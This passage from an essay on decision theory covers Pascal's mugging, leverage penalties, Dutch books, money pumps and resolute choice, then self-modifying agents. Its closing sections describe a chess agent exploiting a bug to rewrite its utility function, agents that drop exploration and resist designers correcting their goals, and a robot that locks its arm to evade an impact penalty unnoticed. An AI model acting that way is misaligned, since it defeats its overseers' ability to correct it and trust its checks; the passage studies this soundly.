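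Together, the two penalties keep the total number of expected lives finite. If the shortest description of a hypothesis has *K* bits, the hypothesis adds at most 100 × 2⁻ᴷ expected lives. With a suitable encoding of descriptions, the factors 2⁻ᴷ add up to at most 1, so the total is at most 100 lives. If the agent then observes something to which it had given probability *q*, the total can rise to at most 100/*q*.

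This also blocks Lin's pump when the prizes are lives. A ticket for a genuine St Petersburg game would have infinite expected value, and no evidence the agent could receive would raise its total that far. The agent therefore assigns zero probability to the ticket being genuine, like the agent in the planet example. Its preferences about such tickets still conflict, as Christiano's proofs showed, but it never has to act on them.

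### A prior that no evidence can overcome

Yudkowsky worried mainly that the leverage penalty might make an agent unable to learn. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for $5, and the agent replies that the chance of this is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then opens a gap in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The agent now accepts that the man has extraordinary powers, but it still refuses to pay because it remains certain that he won't save that many people. Yudkowsky calls this agent Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

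The agent's arithmetic is correct. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, so overcoming odds of a googolplex to one against it would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits. No human experience could supply that much evidence, because the chance that the agent's neurons had become scrambled and produced a false experience would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

The same reasoning can make the agent reject ordinary science. Suppose a colleague shows it simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that future people could use dark energy to run computers, and so create around a googolplex of descendants. Because anyone alive today could affect whether those descendants exist, the agent concludes that the equations must be wrong.

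Stakes that are only astronomical don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. Allowing ten decisive occasions for each fate, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10¹¹ × 10 ÷ 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, because 2²²⁶ is roughly 10⁶⁸. Human eyes send the brain around a million bits per second, so looking around a room on Earth is enough if the creatures who find themselves in one are as rare as these figures imply.

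Most of the improbability of unusual influence has then already been accounted for. If someone wonders whether she is one of 10,000 people whose work will save the galaxies, being one of them is far less surprising, given that she is human, than being human at all. In Yudkowsky's view, a leverage penalty requires only that a person's experiences be as rare as the influence she claims, not that she be modest. Her experiences can be rare enough to support a claim to affect 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, but not a googolplex lives, because far more people would hallucinate being in that position than would actually be in it.

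### Paying a man you think is lying

The Muggle was wrong to keep its $5. Its prior justified its disbelief, but it never multiplied the remaining probability by the stakes.

Yudkowsky corrects this in a second dialogue, in which the mugger promises to save *N* lives and the agent gives his promise a prior probability of 1/*N*. The gap in the sky is at least a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest as if he isn't. The agent's probability therefore rises to at least 10⁹/*N*, and paying saves at least a billion lives in expectation. The agent pays, even though it tells the mugger that he is almost certainly lying. It would do the same for any larger *N*, because its response depends only on the strength of the evidence.

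But this agent has no complexity penalty. When *N* is a googolplex, a penalty factor of 10³⁰ would barely change the agent's belief, but it could reverse the decision. A billion to one is about 30 bits of evidence. With a complexity penalty, if the mugger's story takes 20 bits to describe, the expected benefit after the display is about 950 lives. If it takes 100 bits, the benefit is less than 10⁻²⁰ of a life, and the agent keeps its $5 as the Muggle did, but for a good reason. An agent with Yudkowsky's proposed prior is therefore much harder to mug than his dialogue suggests, unless the story is very simple or the evidence very strong.

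He was still uneasy about the agent that pays, because it acts on a probability of about 10⁹/*N* while the sky is burning, and he thought he would react differently.

### Why the standard Dutch books fail

An agent with a leverage penalty can still bet coherently. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose probabilities violate the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book. Tiny probabilities don't violate those axioms. An agent that gives the mugger's claim a probability of 1/*N* is safe from a Dutch book as long as it gives the claim's negation a probability of 1 − 1/*N* and its other probabilities also follow the axioms.

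A Dutch book can also exploit the way an agent updates its beliefs. The standard way to update is to conditionalize, which means that after seeing evidence, the agent gives each hypothesis the probability it previously had conditional on that evidence. David Lewis proved that an agent with any other updating rule is open to a Dutch book in some learning situations. This is called a diachronic Dutch book because some bets are made before the evidence arrives and others after.

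The Muggle and the agent that pays after the display both conditionalize, so no finite set of bets can guarantee them a loss. Each judges every bet, early or late, by the same prior. A set of bets that lost money whatever happened would have a negative expected value by that prior, so the agent wouldn't plan to accept it. Unlike the agent with a 1 percent threshold, it also wouldn't later want to abandon its plan.

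### Rethinking the prior after a shock

Yudkowsky says that if the sky opened, he would ask whether he had been right to give the mugger so small a chance in the first place, instead of conditionalizing. He thinks a sensible agent that sees ten-billion-to-one evidence for a hypothesis it had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ should suspect both the evidence and the prior rather than settle on 10⁻⁹⁰, because an agent with a good prior would almost never be in that situation. He calls this revision a "super-update" and suggests building it into an AI, though he grants that he hasn't fully specified it.

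Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a diachronic Dutch book that can test this idea. The agent in his example gives event E a 20 percent chance and gives S a 50 percent chance conditional on E, but it will give S a 60 percent chance if E happens.

| | E doesn't happen | E happens, S is true | E happens, S is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 2 cents to win 10 cents if E happens | −2¢ | +8¢ | +8¢ |
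| Sells a $1 ticket on S for 50 cents, void unless E happens | 0 | −50¢ | +50¢ |
| After E, buys a $1 ticket on S for 60 cents | no bet | +40¢ | −60¢ |
| Total | −2¢ | −2¢ | −2¢ |

An agent that looks ahead could refuse the first two bets. But an exploiter can then use the method that worked on the agent with a threshold. He announces that if E happens, he will offer the ticket on S for 59 cents, and asks for 1 cent now to withdraw the offer. The agent knows it would buy the ticket, which by its present probabilities would be worth only 50 cents. It therefore faces a 20 percent chance of losing 9 cents, an expected loss of 1.8 cents. It pays the cent, which it could have kept by declining both offers.

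In the mugger's case, E is the gap in the sky and S is his honesty. Suppose the agent gives E a probability of 10⁻¹² and, on seeing E, would raise the probability of S from practically zero to 1 in 1,000. The sure loss is the product of these two probabilities, or 10⁻¹⁵, times the sum at stake on S. At familiar stakes this is far too small to matter, since the bets would have to be for a thousand trillion dollars to guarantee a loss of one dollar.

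Whether the Dutch book applies depends on what the agent knows about its own future revisions. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, someone who picks new probabilities after seeing the evidence isn't open to a Dutch book, however he picks them. A bookie can exploit him only if he fixed a rule for revising his probabilities in advance. Yudkowsky has no such rule when he looks at the sky and starts to think again.

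An AI would have a rule for revising its prior, because its program would determine the revisions. *Radical Probabilism*, an essay that defends changes of belief other than conditionalization, objects that the Dutch book assumes a bookie who knows how the agent will update. If the bookie has studied the program and the agent can't predict its own revisions, the bookie profits from inside information, and the agent's loss isn't evidence of a defect. But this objection fails if the agent knows its rule as well as the bookie does.

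Such an agent could protect itself by raising its present probability for the mugger's claim to match the one it would assign later. If it would assign the claim a probability of 1 in 1,000 after an event with a chance of 10⁻¹², it should assign at least 10⁻¹⁵ now. But 10⁻¹⁵ times *N* is still an enormous number of lives, so the agent would have to pay without seeing any display. Yudkowsky's mugger makes this argument and asks for his $5. The agent can accept a tiny sure loss, pay every mugger who promises enough, or give up super-updates and conditionalize, like the man who pays someone he thinks is lying.

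### Is limited computing power an excuse?

Yudkowsky admits that his reply to the mugger is incoherent, but defends it by pointing out that nobody has unlimited computing power. In his mathematical analogy, someone who accepts a set of axioms may give a theorem a 50 percent chance because they can't see whether it follows from the axioms. If they then see a lemma that makes the proof obvious, they may give the lemma and the theorem together a 90 percent chance. This contradicts their earlier estimate, since the two together can't be more probable than the theorem alone, but they had no way to work out every consequence of the axioms. Likewise, an agent could learn from strong evidence that it had reasoned badly about its prior. Yudkowsky insists that the mugger must actually produce this evidence, not just ask the agent to imagine it.

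Alex Mennen (2017), in *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty*, argues that the comparison with the mathematician supports the mugger. The mathematician only needs to think of the lemma and doesn't need to observe anything. An agent that has imagined the gap in the sky, and worked out that it would then give the mugger's claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, has already done the thinking, so it evidently had enough computing power. The figures of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵ come from Mennen's version of this argument.

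Mennen seems to be right about an agent that can state its own rule. An agent with limited computing power can be excused for not knowing what it will conclude, but that doesn't justify ignoring a conclusion it has already reached. Imagining the evidence still differs somewhat from seeing it. A real gap in the sky would give the agent reason to spend years examining its prior, and it can't know in advance what it would find. But it could estimate its chance of finding a serious mistake, and any ordinary estimate would be far above 1/*N*.

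A commenter on Mennen's essay makes a different argument about computation. The commenter says that calculating a very small probability accurately takes so much effort that an agent might reasonably not bother. Mennen replies that if utility has no upper limit, almost any amount of effort may be worthwhile, and that an agent that can't make an accurate estimate has to use its best one.

One can also question whether diachronic Dutch books prove anything. They are sometimes used to support the Reflection principle, which requires an agent's present probability for a claim to match the probability it expects to have later. This principle can't always be right, because someone who knows that a drug will convince him that he can fly shouldn't believe now that he can. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the Dutch book argument for Reflection fallacious, but holds that it is irrational,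 under suitable conditions, to carry out changes of belief that violate the principle. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* defends some cases of self-doubt against a test meant to separate good diachronic Dutch book arguments from bad ones.

An agent could use this defence if it regarded its future belief in the mugger as a malfunction, but then it should try to prevent the super-update. Yudkowsky wants an AI to make that update because he thinks it would correct a mistake, and an agent that agrees with him has no obvious reason to ignore the correction until it happens.

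### Is the prior too confident?

A coherent prior can still be badly calibrated, meaning that events with almost no probability under it happen much more often than that probability implies. An agent with such a prior loses bets about the world, but not in every possible case, so this is a different fault from being open to a Dutch book.

Mennen tests the prior with a bet at ordinary stakes. Suppose that after the sky opens, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the *N* lives, some unlikely claim X is also true. Someone else later offers you a bet on X. Most people would cautiously treat the mugger's remark as useful information and accept the bet at good enough odds. An agent with a leverage penalty would see no reason to, because it still puts the chance that he is honest at only about 10⁹/*N*. Mennen concludes that people don't have such a prior, and that they refuse the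 mugger because their utility is bounded.

Mennen also suggests a minimum probability for any hypothesis about the world. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could never favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10 to the power of 10²⁶ to one, and Mennen would give no hypothesis less than one chance in that number. Probabilities would still add up to 1, because nobody could consider enough separate hypotheses for the minimums to total more than that. Under this rule, a mugger who makes a large enough promise can exploit any agent with unbounded utility, so the rule is useful only to someone who rejects unbounded utility.

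A commenter defends assigning very small probabilities with the example of a lottery in which a computer picks a whole number up to 10 to the power of 10²⁷. The chance that it picks 3 is far below Mennen's minimum, and it is reasonable to assign that probability. The commenter adds that a gap in the sky shows only that the mugger is very powerful. It would look the same whether he could affect 10¹⁰⁰ people or *N*, so it is no evidence for the larger number. Both points show that the prior can be reasonable, but the odds that the mugger has such powers are unknown, unlike the odds in the lottery.

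Yudkowsky describes a world in which his prior would be correct. Every universe that a computer program could generate exists, and each gets a share of reality that halves with every extra bit in its program. That share is divided equally among the *N* points in the universe's network of causes, so each point gets 1/*N* of it, and the leverage penalty would match the real frequencies. He doesn't claim that reality is like this. The example shows that the complexity and leverage penalties are consistent with each other, but not that they are well calibrated.

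### When the choice belongs to many copies

Hanson's argument assumes that the agent's position is a random draw from everyone who exists. Mennen tries to avoid this assumption by asking which policy the agent should have adopted before it met anyone. Suppose there are *N* copies of you. A being with power over all of them disguises itself, asks one copy for $5, and kills the others if that copy refuses. One copy is certain to be chosen, so it isn't a coincidence that one of them has great influence. A policy of paying would then save almost *N* lives, and the hypothesis isn't improbable enough to cancel that benefit.

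A commenter objected that the agent must also consider a much more probable world with *N* copies and no such being, in which ordinary liars approach some of them. A policy of paying would cost a vast number of those copies $5 each. Mennen accepted the objection and replied in a follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, that there might be *N*² copies, *N* of whom meet honest muggers with power over *N* others each. Paying is then better again. Considering *N*² copies who meet only liars reverses the answer, considering *N*³ copies with more honest muggers reverses it back, and so on. He compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge.

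The follow-up traces the disagreement to two ways of reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random person from whichever world is real, which gives roughly Hanson's 1 in *N*. Under the self-indication assumption, worlds with more people are also more likely to be yours. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone can bet on which. Someone who cares equally about every winner should bet on two people at odds of up to 2 to 1, because that bet pays out twice if it wins, and this agrees with the self-indication assumption. But the assumption doesn't give definite probabilities if the expected number of people is infinite.

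The penalty helps an agent that evaluates a single act, but an agent that evaluates a policy for all its copies needs something more. Mennen notes that the sums would converge if each life counted in proportion to its share of a fixed total of reality, as in Yudkowsky's picture. Total utility would then be bounded if there were also a fixed limit on how good or bad any single experience could be. He doubts that lives have such shares, and if they don't, he sees no reason to care less about someone because of where in the universe she lives.

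### How much a display can earn

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* calls the mugging a money pump and proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the promise, to limit the agent's losses. Under this prior, the mugger gains nothing by promising more, but he can still try to get paid by putting on a convincing display. If the display is a thousand times as likely from an honest mugger as from a liar, it makes paying him a thousand times as valuable.

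By the agent's own probabilities, a liar can rarely fake a convincing display. If a display is a thousand times as likely when the mugger is honest, a liar has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. A stronger display persuades the agent to pay more but is correspondingly harder to fake, so the agent doesn't expect to lose by paying. If illusionists are better than the agent thinks, its probabilities are poorly calibrated and it will pay too many of them. Even then, the losses would not be certain, since the agent might really save *N* lives.

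An agent has a simpler reason to refuse the man in the street and pay the man who opens the sky. Paying for words alone would encourage everyone to approach the agent with a story. Paying the man who opens the sky doesn't create this incentive, because someone who can do that could get $5 more easily in other ways. An agent following this policy doesn't need to think that the mugger's chance of being honest is as low as 1/*N*.

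An agent with unbounded utility can't use this reasoning in place of the penalty, though. Attracting more liars costs a finite amount of money. Without a penalty, even a tiny chance that one claimant is telling the truth about *N* lives outweighs that cost, so the agent would welcome more claimants and pay them all.

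## Can an agent escape exploitation by sticking to a plan or binding itself?

An agent that ignores small probabilities can end up paying for nothing because it expects to want something later that it doesn't want now. It can try to protect itself by predicting its later choices, keeping to its original plan, removing some later options, or refusing to trade with people it suspects. Keeping to a plan defeats the pump with the X and Y contracts. But it can also commit the agent to a huge risk for a tiny gain, and a plan made early enough may ignore almost everything that later happens to the agent.

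### Predicting later choices

An agent that uses backward induction starts with the last choice it might face and works out what it would do there. It then treats that choice as settled and considers the choice before it, and so on back to the present. This is why the agent with the Y contract pays 1 to prevent an exchange that it would later accept.

An agent that treated each choice as its last would not pay, because it would expect to keep its Y contract. But it would be exploited by the pump that starts with an X contract, which an agent using backward induction avoids.

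Backward induction also protects the agent from accepting a tiny chance through a series of larger ones. Suppose the agent ignores only chances below 1 percent. Someone offers it a 1 percent chance of $10, and it pays one cent if it loses. If it wins, it may exchange the $10 for a 1 percent chance of $10,000, then the $10,000 for a 1 percent chance of $10 million, and so on. An agent that considers one bet at a time accepts them all. After eight bets, its chance of winning all eight is 1 in 10¹⁶, the same as Pascal's.

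An agent that looks ahead knows it would accept the eighth bet. Accepting the seventh would therefore give it only a 1 in 10,000 chance of the final prize. It ignores chances that small, so it would refuse the seventh. It would accept the sixth, because if it won, it would refuse the next bet and keep the prize. The pattern alternates back to the first bet, which it refuses. With seven bets instead of eight, it would accept the first and refuse the second. The agent avoids the long shot, but whether it accepts the first bet depends on whether the number of later offers is odd or even.

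In the pump with the Y contract, paying the fee ends the dealings, so the agent doesn't have to predict what it would do after a mistake. If refusing the fee were rational, the agent would reach the exchange without having made a mistake, and would accept the exchange. It would then have an X contract, which it likes less than a Y contract minus 1, so refusing can't have been rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) use this kind of argument against cyclic preferences in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

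### Keeping to the plan

A resolute agent refuses both the fee and the exchange. If the event occurs, it keeps 10 units for certain, although it would now rather have X, which it values at 20. In the series of bets, it can plan to accept the first bet and then stop, and it will follow that plan. These results are easy to accept.

The same approach gives a much worse result when the improbable outcome is a loss. Suppose the agent has a contract that pays $1 unless an event with a 2 percent probability occurs. If the event occurs, the contract becomes a gamble with a 49 percent chance of losing $1 million and a 51 percent chance of winning $1. The agent can then cancel the gamble for free.

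| | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing $1 million if the agent won't cancel | 0.98%, which it ignores | 49% |
| Value of a plan not to cancel | $1 | about −$490,000 |
| Value of a plan to cancel | $0.98 | $0 |

Before the event, the agent prefers to plan not to cancel, because cancelling would cost it a 2 percent chance of a dollar. If it is resolute, it keeps to this plan when the event happens and accepts a 49 percent chance of losing $1 million when it could have walked away. The loss could be any size. Cutting off the tails doesn't prevent this, because the chance of the loss, as judged before the event, is 0.98 percent, which falls entirely within the worst 1 percent that is cut off.

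An agent that isn't resolute does no better. It foresees that it would cancel, so it pays someone a cent to take away its right to cancel. It is sure to lose the cent, but that matters far less than the risk it can no longer cancel.

A designer could try a narrower rule, such as never paying for something the agent could keep for free. In the pump with the Y contract, the agent would refuse the fee but still accept the exchange later. It would end up with an X contract, which it now ranks below the Y contract minus 1. The rule also allows some wasteful purchases. Suppose the agent has an X contract and can buy a Y contract for 1 unit, with an exchange back to X offered later, or the same Y contract for 2 units, with no later offer. It buys the more expensive one because it expects that it would exchange the cheaper one back for X.

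### Is it rational to be resolute?

*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects several forms of resolute choice. In the simplest form, an agent follows its plan even when it would now prefer not to. Gustafsson replies that an agent's preferences over final outcomes should already take into account everything it cares about, so if it still prefers to depart from the plan, nothing is left to justify keeping to it.

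The best defence is that the agent is better off for being resolute. After the event it holds Y, whereas if it couldn't rely on itself, it would have paid the fee and would hold Y minus 1. Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in 1990, held a view of this kind. According to Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, McClennen thinks the agent should follow its plan because the plan is a reasonable compromise between what it wants at different times, and the agent does better at each of those times than it otherwise would. He doesn't think that adopting a plan is enough to oblige the agent to follow it later.

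Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt a plan, but not that it is still a good reason to follow the plan when the time comes. After the event, the agent is choosing between Y and X rather than between Y and Y minus 1, and it prefers X.

McClennen's defence is fairly persuasive when keeping to the plan means the agent gives up a prize it would have liked slightly better. It is much less persuasive in the cancellation case. The agent again avoids a fee by being resolute, so at both times it is a cent better off than if it had paid. But after the event, it could have escaped a 49 percent chance of losing $1 million, and an agent that gave any weight to its later wishes would not call this a reasonable compromise.

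Some versions of resolute choice don't conflict with the agent's present preferences. In one, the agent comes to care about keeping to its plans, or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs, since the fact that the agent could once have had something for free is no reason to choose differently now that it can't. In a weaker version, the agent keeps to its plan only if it doesn't prefer to depart from it. This is easier to accept, but it gives no protection here, because the discounting agent clearly prefers X.

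### Removing later options

The agent could instead bind itself so that it cannot depart from its plan. Gustafsson gives the example of Odysseus, who can sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or untied. Being tied up is an extra option that requires a rope. An agent that only decides to refuse the exchange can still accept it.

If the agent can bind itself for free, it loses nothing to the exploiter. If binding costs half a unit, the agent pays that to whoever sells the means of binding, rather than paying the exploiter 1 unit. It has still paid for something it could have kept by declining the exchange. If binding costs more than the exploiter's fee, the agent pays the fee, as it would have if it couldn't bind itself. Paying the exploiter to leave also removes a later option.

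Staying ignorant can protect the agent in the same way as binding itself. If the agent doesn't know whether the 25 percent event has occurred when the exploiter offers the exchange, it still compares the two contracts as it did at the start, and keeps Y. It would therefore pay up to 2.5 units not to find out. Lin also pays to avoid learning her result, but her reason is that her utility is unbounded. This agent pays because it expects a chance it now ignores to grow large enough to count.

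None of these devices corrects the plan itself. In the cancellation case, the agent would use the rope to tie itself to the gamble.

### Making all the choices together

Rabinowicz argues that all the standard pumps and Dutch books rely on the agent choosing piecemeal. A "disunified" agent considers each offer when it comes, even if it predicts how it will respond to the others. A unified agent makes a single choice among combinations of responses to all present and future offers. If it can add up the payoffs and prefers more money to less, it will never choose a combination that leaves it worse off in every case than another available combination.

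On this view, a money pump shows only that an agent should have preferences that make it safe to decide things one at a time if it wants to decide that way. Rabinowicz thinks agents usually do want this when choices are spread over time, because combining the choices requires an agent to compare complicated alternatives and control its own behaviour far into the future. Offers made at the same moment are much easier to consider together. He therefore finds pumps that unfold over time more convincing than the classic Dutch books, in which the agent has to disregard other bets on offer.

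Unified choice would save an agent from the 200 trades that each risk $1,000 on a different ball, because the agent would see that together they cost it $998 whichever ball came out. It would also save the narrow bracketer who considers gains and losses separately. But it would not stop an agent that uses the simplest form of discounting from paying $20 to exchange a bonus ticket for a plain one, because that is a single trade with nothing to combine it with. Rabinowicz's claim holds only because he assumes that the agent acts on its preference for being better off, which this agent doesn't do.

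### When does the agent make its plan?

A unified agent has to evaluate its plan at a particular time. If it makes a new plan whenever it learns something, it will change its mind after the 25 percent event and lose its protection. To be safe against every pump, it would have to make one plan at the very beginning and stick to it.

Sticking to a plan made at the start is disastrous for an agent that ignores each improbable outcome separately. Seven tosses of a fair coin can come out in 128 ways, each with a probability of about 0.8 percent. If the agent ignores outcomes this improbable and counts each sequence as a separate outcome, it ignores all of them when it plans before the tosses. A life contains far more than seven uncertain events, so almost every situation the agent will ever be in was at least this improbable at the start, and a plan made then would hardly guide it. Suppose the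 agent arrives at a junction that it had a 0.8 percent chance of reaching, where one road is safe and the other carries a 50 percent risk of death. When the agent made its plan, that risk was only 0.4 percent, so the plan gives it no reason to prefer the safe road.

The agent could group its possible lives by how good they are, but there are so many slightly different totals that each may still fall below the threshold. It could use broader groups, such as "lives" and "dies", but then its choices depend on the choice of groups. Or it could replan whenever it meets something it had ignored. It would then replan almost constantly, which being resolute was supposed to prevent.

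Tail discounting largely avoids this problem, because an improbable outcome still counts if it lies in the middle 98 percent. The online *Summary* of Kosonen's essay *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives the example of human extinction, which plausibly isn't in either tail because the chances of something worse and of something better are both large enough.

Planning early even improves tail discounting when small chances recur. Suppose the agent expects 1,000 separate offers of a 0.5 percent chance of 1,000 units, each at a price of 2.5 units. Each offer looks worthless to the agent on its own, but a plan to accept them all gives it a 99.3 percent chance of winning at least one prize. On average, it wins five prizes, worth 5,000 units in total, for 2,500. An agent that plans this way therefore treats common small risks much as an expected-value maximizer would. It still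 refuses Pascal's mugger, because it would have to meet about 100 trillion such muggers before the chance that at least one kept his word reached 1 percent.

But a plan made early still goes wrong in lives that are already going badly. Suppose the agent's worst possible outcome is a financial disaster with a probability of 0.9 percent. If it happens, the agent can accept a loss of $500,000 or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of full recovery and a 99 percent chance of losing $10 million. Both losses fall entirely within the worst 1 percent, so the agent ignores the difference between them. It does count the chance of recovery, which moves a little probability out of that tail and into the range of ordinary lives. The agent therefore plans to gamble, and if it is resolute, it will do so when the disaster happens.

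Two agents that now have the same money, beliefs and options can also have to choose differently because of what was probable when they made their plans years ago. If a second agent had a 3 percent chance of the same disaster when it made its plan, most of its losses would lie outside the tail and it would accept the $500,000 loss.

### If nobody can run the pump

To run the pump, the exploiter has to know the agent's threshold, find prizes and an event with suitable odds, and convince the agent that he will return with his offer. One contributor to the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* thinks people recognize such schemes and send the schemer away, as they would Pascal's mugger.

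A discounting agent could adopt the same policy, but sending the man away once may not be enough, because he could repeat his offer. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a pump with this kind of persistent exploiter. The dean makes three offers in all to the professor with cyclic preferences, repeating any offer she refuses. She would accept the last one whatever contract she held, since each exchange gives her something she prefers. Reasoning backwards, she finds that accepting the first offer will leave her with contract A minus $60, while refusing it will leave her with B minus $40. She prefers A to B, so if the fees are too small to change her preferences, she accepts all three offers.

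An agent can escape a persistent exploiter only by refusing every offer, even one it wants. The discounting agent would have to turn down a free exchange of Y for X because of who was offering it, which is another way of being resolute. It would also lose good trades with honest people, because their offers look the same as an exploiter's. An agent that refused to deal with anyone suspicious could still waste money when no exploiter was involved, for example by paying a lawyer to remove an option from a contract.

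Still, the practical danger seems small. In the pump with the Y contract, the agent never pays more than 2.5 units. If one stranger in 10,000 tried this pump, the expected loss would be at most 0.00025 units per stranger. Someone who cares only about such losses could reasonably tolerate them if the rule prevented larger ones.

Isaac Levi defended a similar attitude. As Rabinowicz reports, Levi argued that an agent caught in a pump over time never chooses an option worse than another available to it. At the first offer, the agent cannot control what it will do later, so refusing every offer isn't one of its options. The pump imposes a tax on the agent's preferences, and Levi said that changing them to avoid the tax is like deciding that the grapes one can't reach are sour.

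Rabinowicz replied by imagining an agent that could choose its whole course of action at the start but never does. This agent could refuse everything, just as the victim of an ordinary Dutch book could refuse every bet. Levi answered that such an agent is irrational simply because it ignores some of its options, whether or not it loses money. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since nobody considers every option they have.

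Gustafsson, who uses money pumps only as evidence about preferences, isn't troubled by the finding that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly. If they escape by changing their preferences, they have learned the argument's intended lesson. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses the converse problem, that an agent may be able to avoid exploitation without removing the irrationality behind it. An agent that hides from exploiters, or buys a way to bind itself, still has the same preferences.

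Whether the pump reveals a fault in the discounting agent remains open to dispute. The agent reverses its preference between two prizes when it learns that both have become available. Gustafsson counts this as a fault because he assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about. A defender of resolute choice rejects that assumption and can regard the pump as harmless. But a defender who also ignores small probabilities then has to accept the gamble with a 49 percent chance of losing $1 million, and that gamble can arise without an exploiter.

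## When does a self-modifying agent preserve its own rules?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can replace a rule that made it exploitable, instead of hiding from exploiters or committing to a plan. Whether it does so depends mainly on how it evaluates the change. An agent that foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function normally keeps that function, but it will drop any other feature that it expects to give worse results by the same standard.

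### The argument for goal preservation

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would kill people after taking it, and he doesn't want that now, even though he would be content with the result afterwards. Yudkowsky (2016) uses this example in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* and adds that an agent that wants only paperclips has the same reason to keep wanting them.

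The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions share them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem and showed that the argument fails for some kinds of agent.

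At each step in the model, an agent picks an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and also picks the utility function or the policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) it will have at the next step. If it picks the one it already has, the agent does not modify itself. Each step brings between 0 and 1 unit of utility and counts for a fixed fraction γ as much as the step before. If γ is 0.9, the total can't exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10.

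One of their examples is an agent that earns rewards for playing chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives 1 at every step, whatever happens on the board. Suppose that, measured by its original function, the agent expects 6 units if it keeps playing well, but would get only 1 after the change because it would play carelessly. Whether it makes the change depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

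| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The changed one | 1 | 6 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent makes it, and may afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its high scores. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it doesn't realize that the change would affect how it plays. It could ruin itself by accident, like a robot that damages its own circuits without expecting to act any differently.

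Under the theorem about realistic agents, if the agent's first policy is the best one by its first utility function, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by that function. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so it expects less utility from a policy that would choose badly after some observation than from its present one. Adopting such a policy would therefore not be optimal. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues show that no optimal policy makes a harmful modification, though the agent may still make harmless ones, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

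### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires an agent that optimizes perfectly and knows exactly what each modification will do. It also requires what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence. This means the utility function doesn't reward or punish changes to the agent as such, and the agent expects its surroundings to respond only to its outward actions. Without this assumption, even a realistic agent may give up its goals. For example, a paperclip maximizer that expected to make only a million paperclips by itself would accept an offer of a billion paperclips to start wanting staples instead.

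The theorem has other limits. It covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might behave badly in situations that never arise. It doesn't directly cover agents with unbounded utility, because total utility in the model can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). It also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports whether it has won.

An agent that keeps its utility function may still remove other features that its designer wanted. An agent that always does what looks best may never find out that something else is better, so designers often make it try other actions now and then. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may remove this feature, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. If designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. It will also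 resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function.

### An agent that locks its own arm

An agent can also keep a rule but get around it by limiting what it will be able to do later. This can happen with impact penalties, which some AI researchers have proposed to discourage large side effects. One kind of penalty measures an action's impact by how much it changes how well the agent could pursue some other goal, compared with waiting for one step.

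Suppose a robot would earn 10 units for carrying a parcel to a desk with a lever beside it. Its penalty is based on how well it could achieve another goal in one move. That goal is to pull the lever, which would be worth 15 units. The robot can't reach the lever in one move from where it starts, but it could from the desk. Walking to the desk therefore raises what it could achieve from 0 to 15. The robot would be penalized 15 units for this, even though it has no wish to pull the lever, and the penalty outweighs the reward of 10.

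So the robot locks its arm before it sets off. Locking it incurs no penalty, because the lever is still out of reach and the robot's prospects one move ahead stay at zero. With its arm locked, the robot can walk to the desk without a penalty and earn the full 10 units.

The robot's preferences are not dynamically consistent. Before setting off, it prefers that its later self be unable to pull the lever. If it were already at the desk with a working arm, it would not prefer this, because the penalty for getting there would be in the past. Locking the arm then would also add a new penalty of 15, because it would change what the robot could achieve.

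This happens because the penalty depends on the best the robot could do with the actions available to it. If the penalty depended only on the state of the world and a comparison state, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the robot would gain nothing by removing its own options. But the distinction depends partly on how the designer models the robot, since the locked arm could be described as a different state of the world instead of a smaller set of actions. The robot would then count as consistent, although it still locks its arm. Someone who checked only whether the penalty was still in the code would conclude that the rule had survived, and would miss that the robot had found a way to avoid the penalty.

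### Tiling

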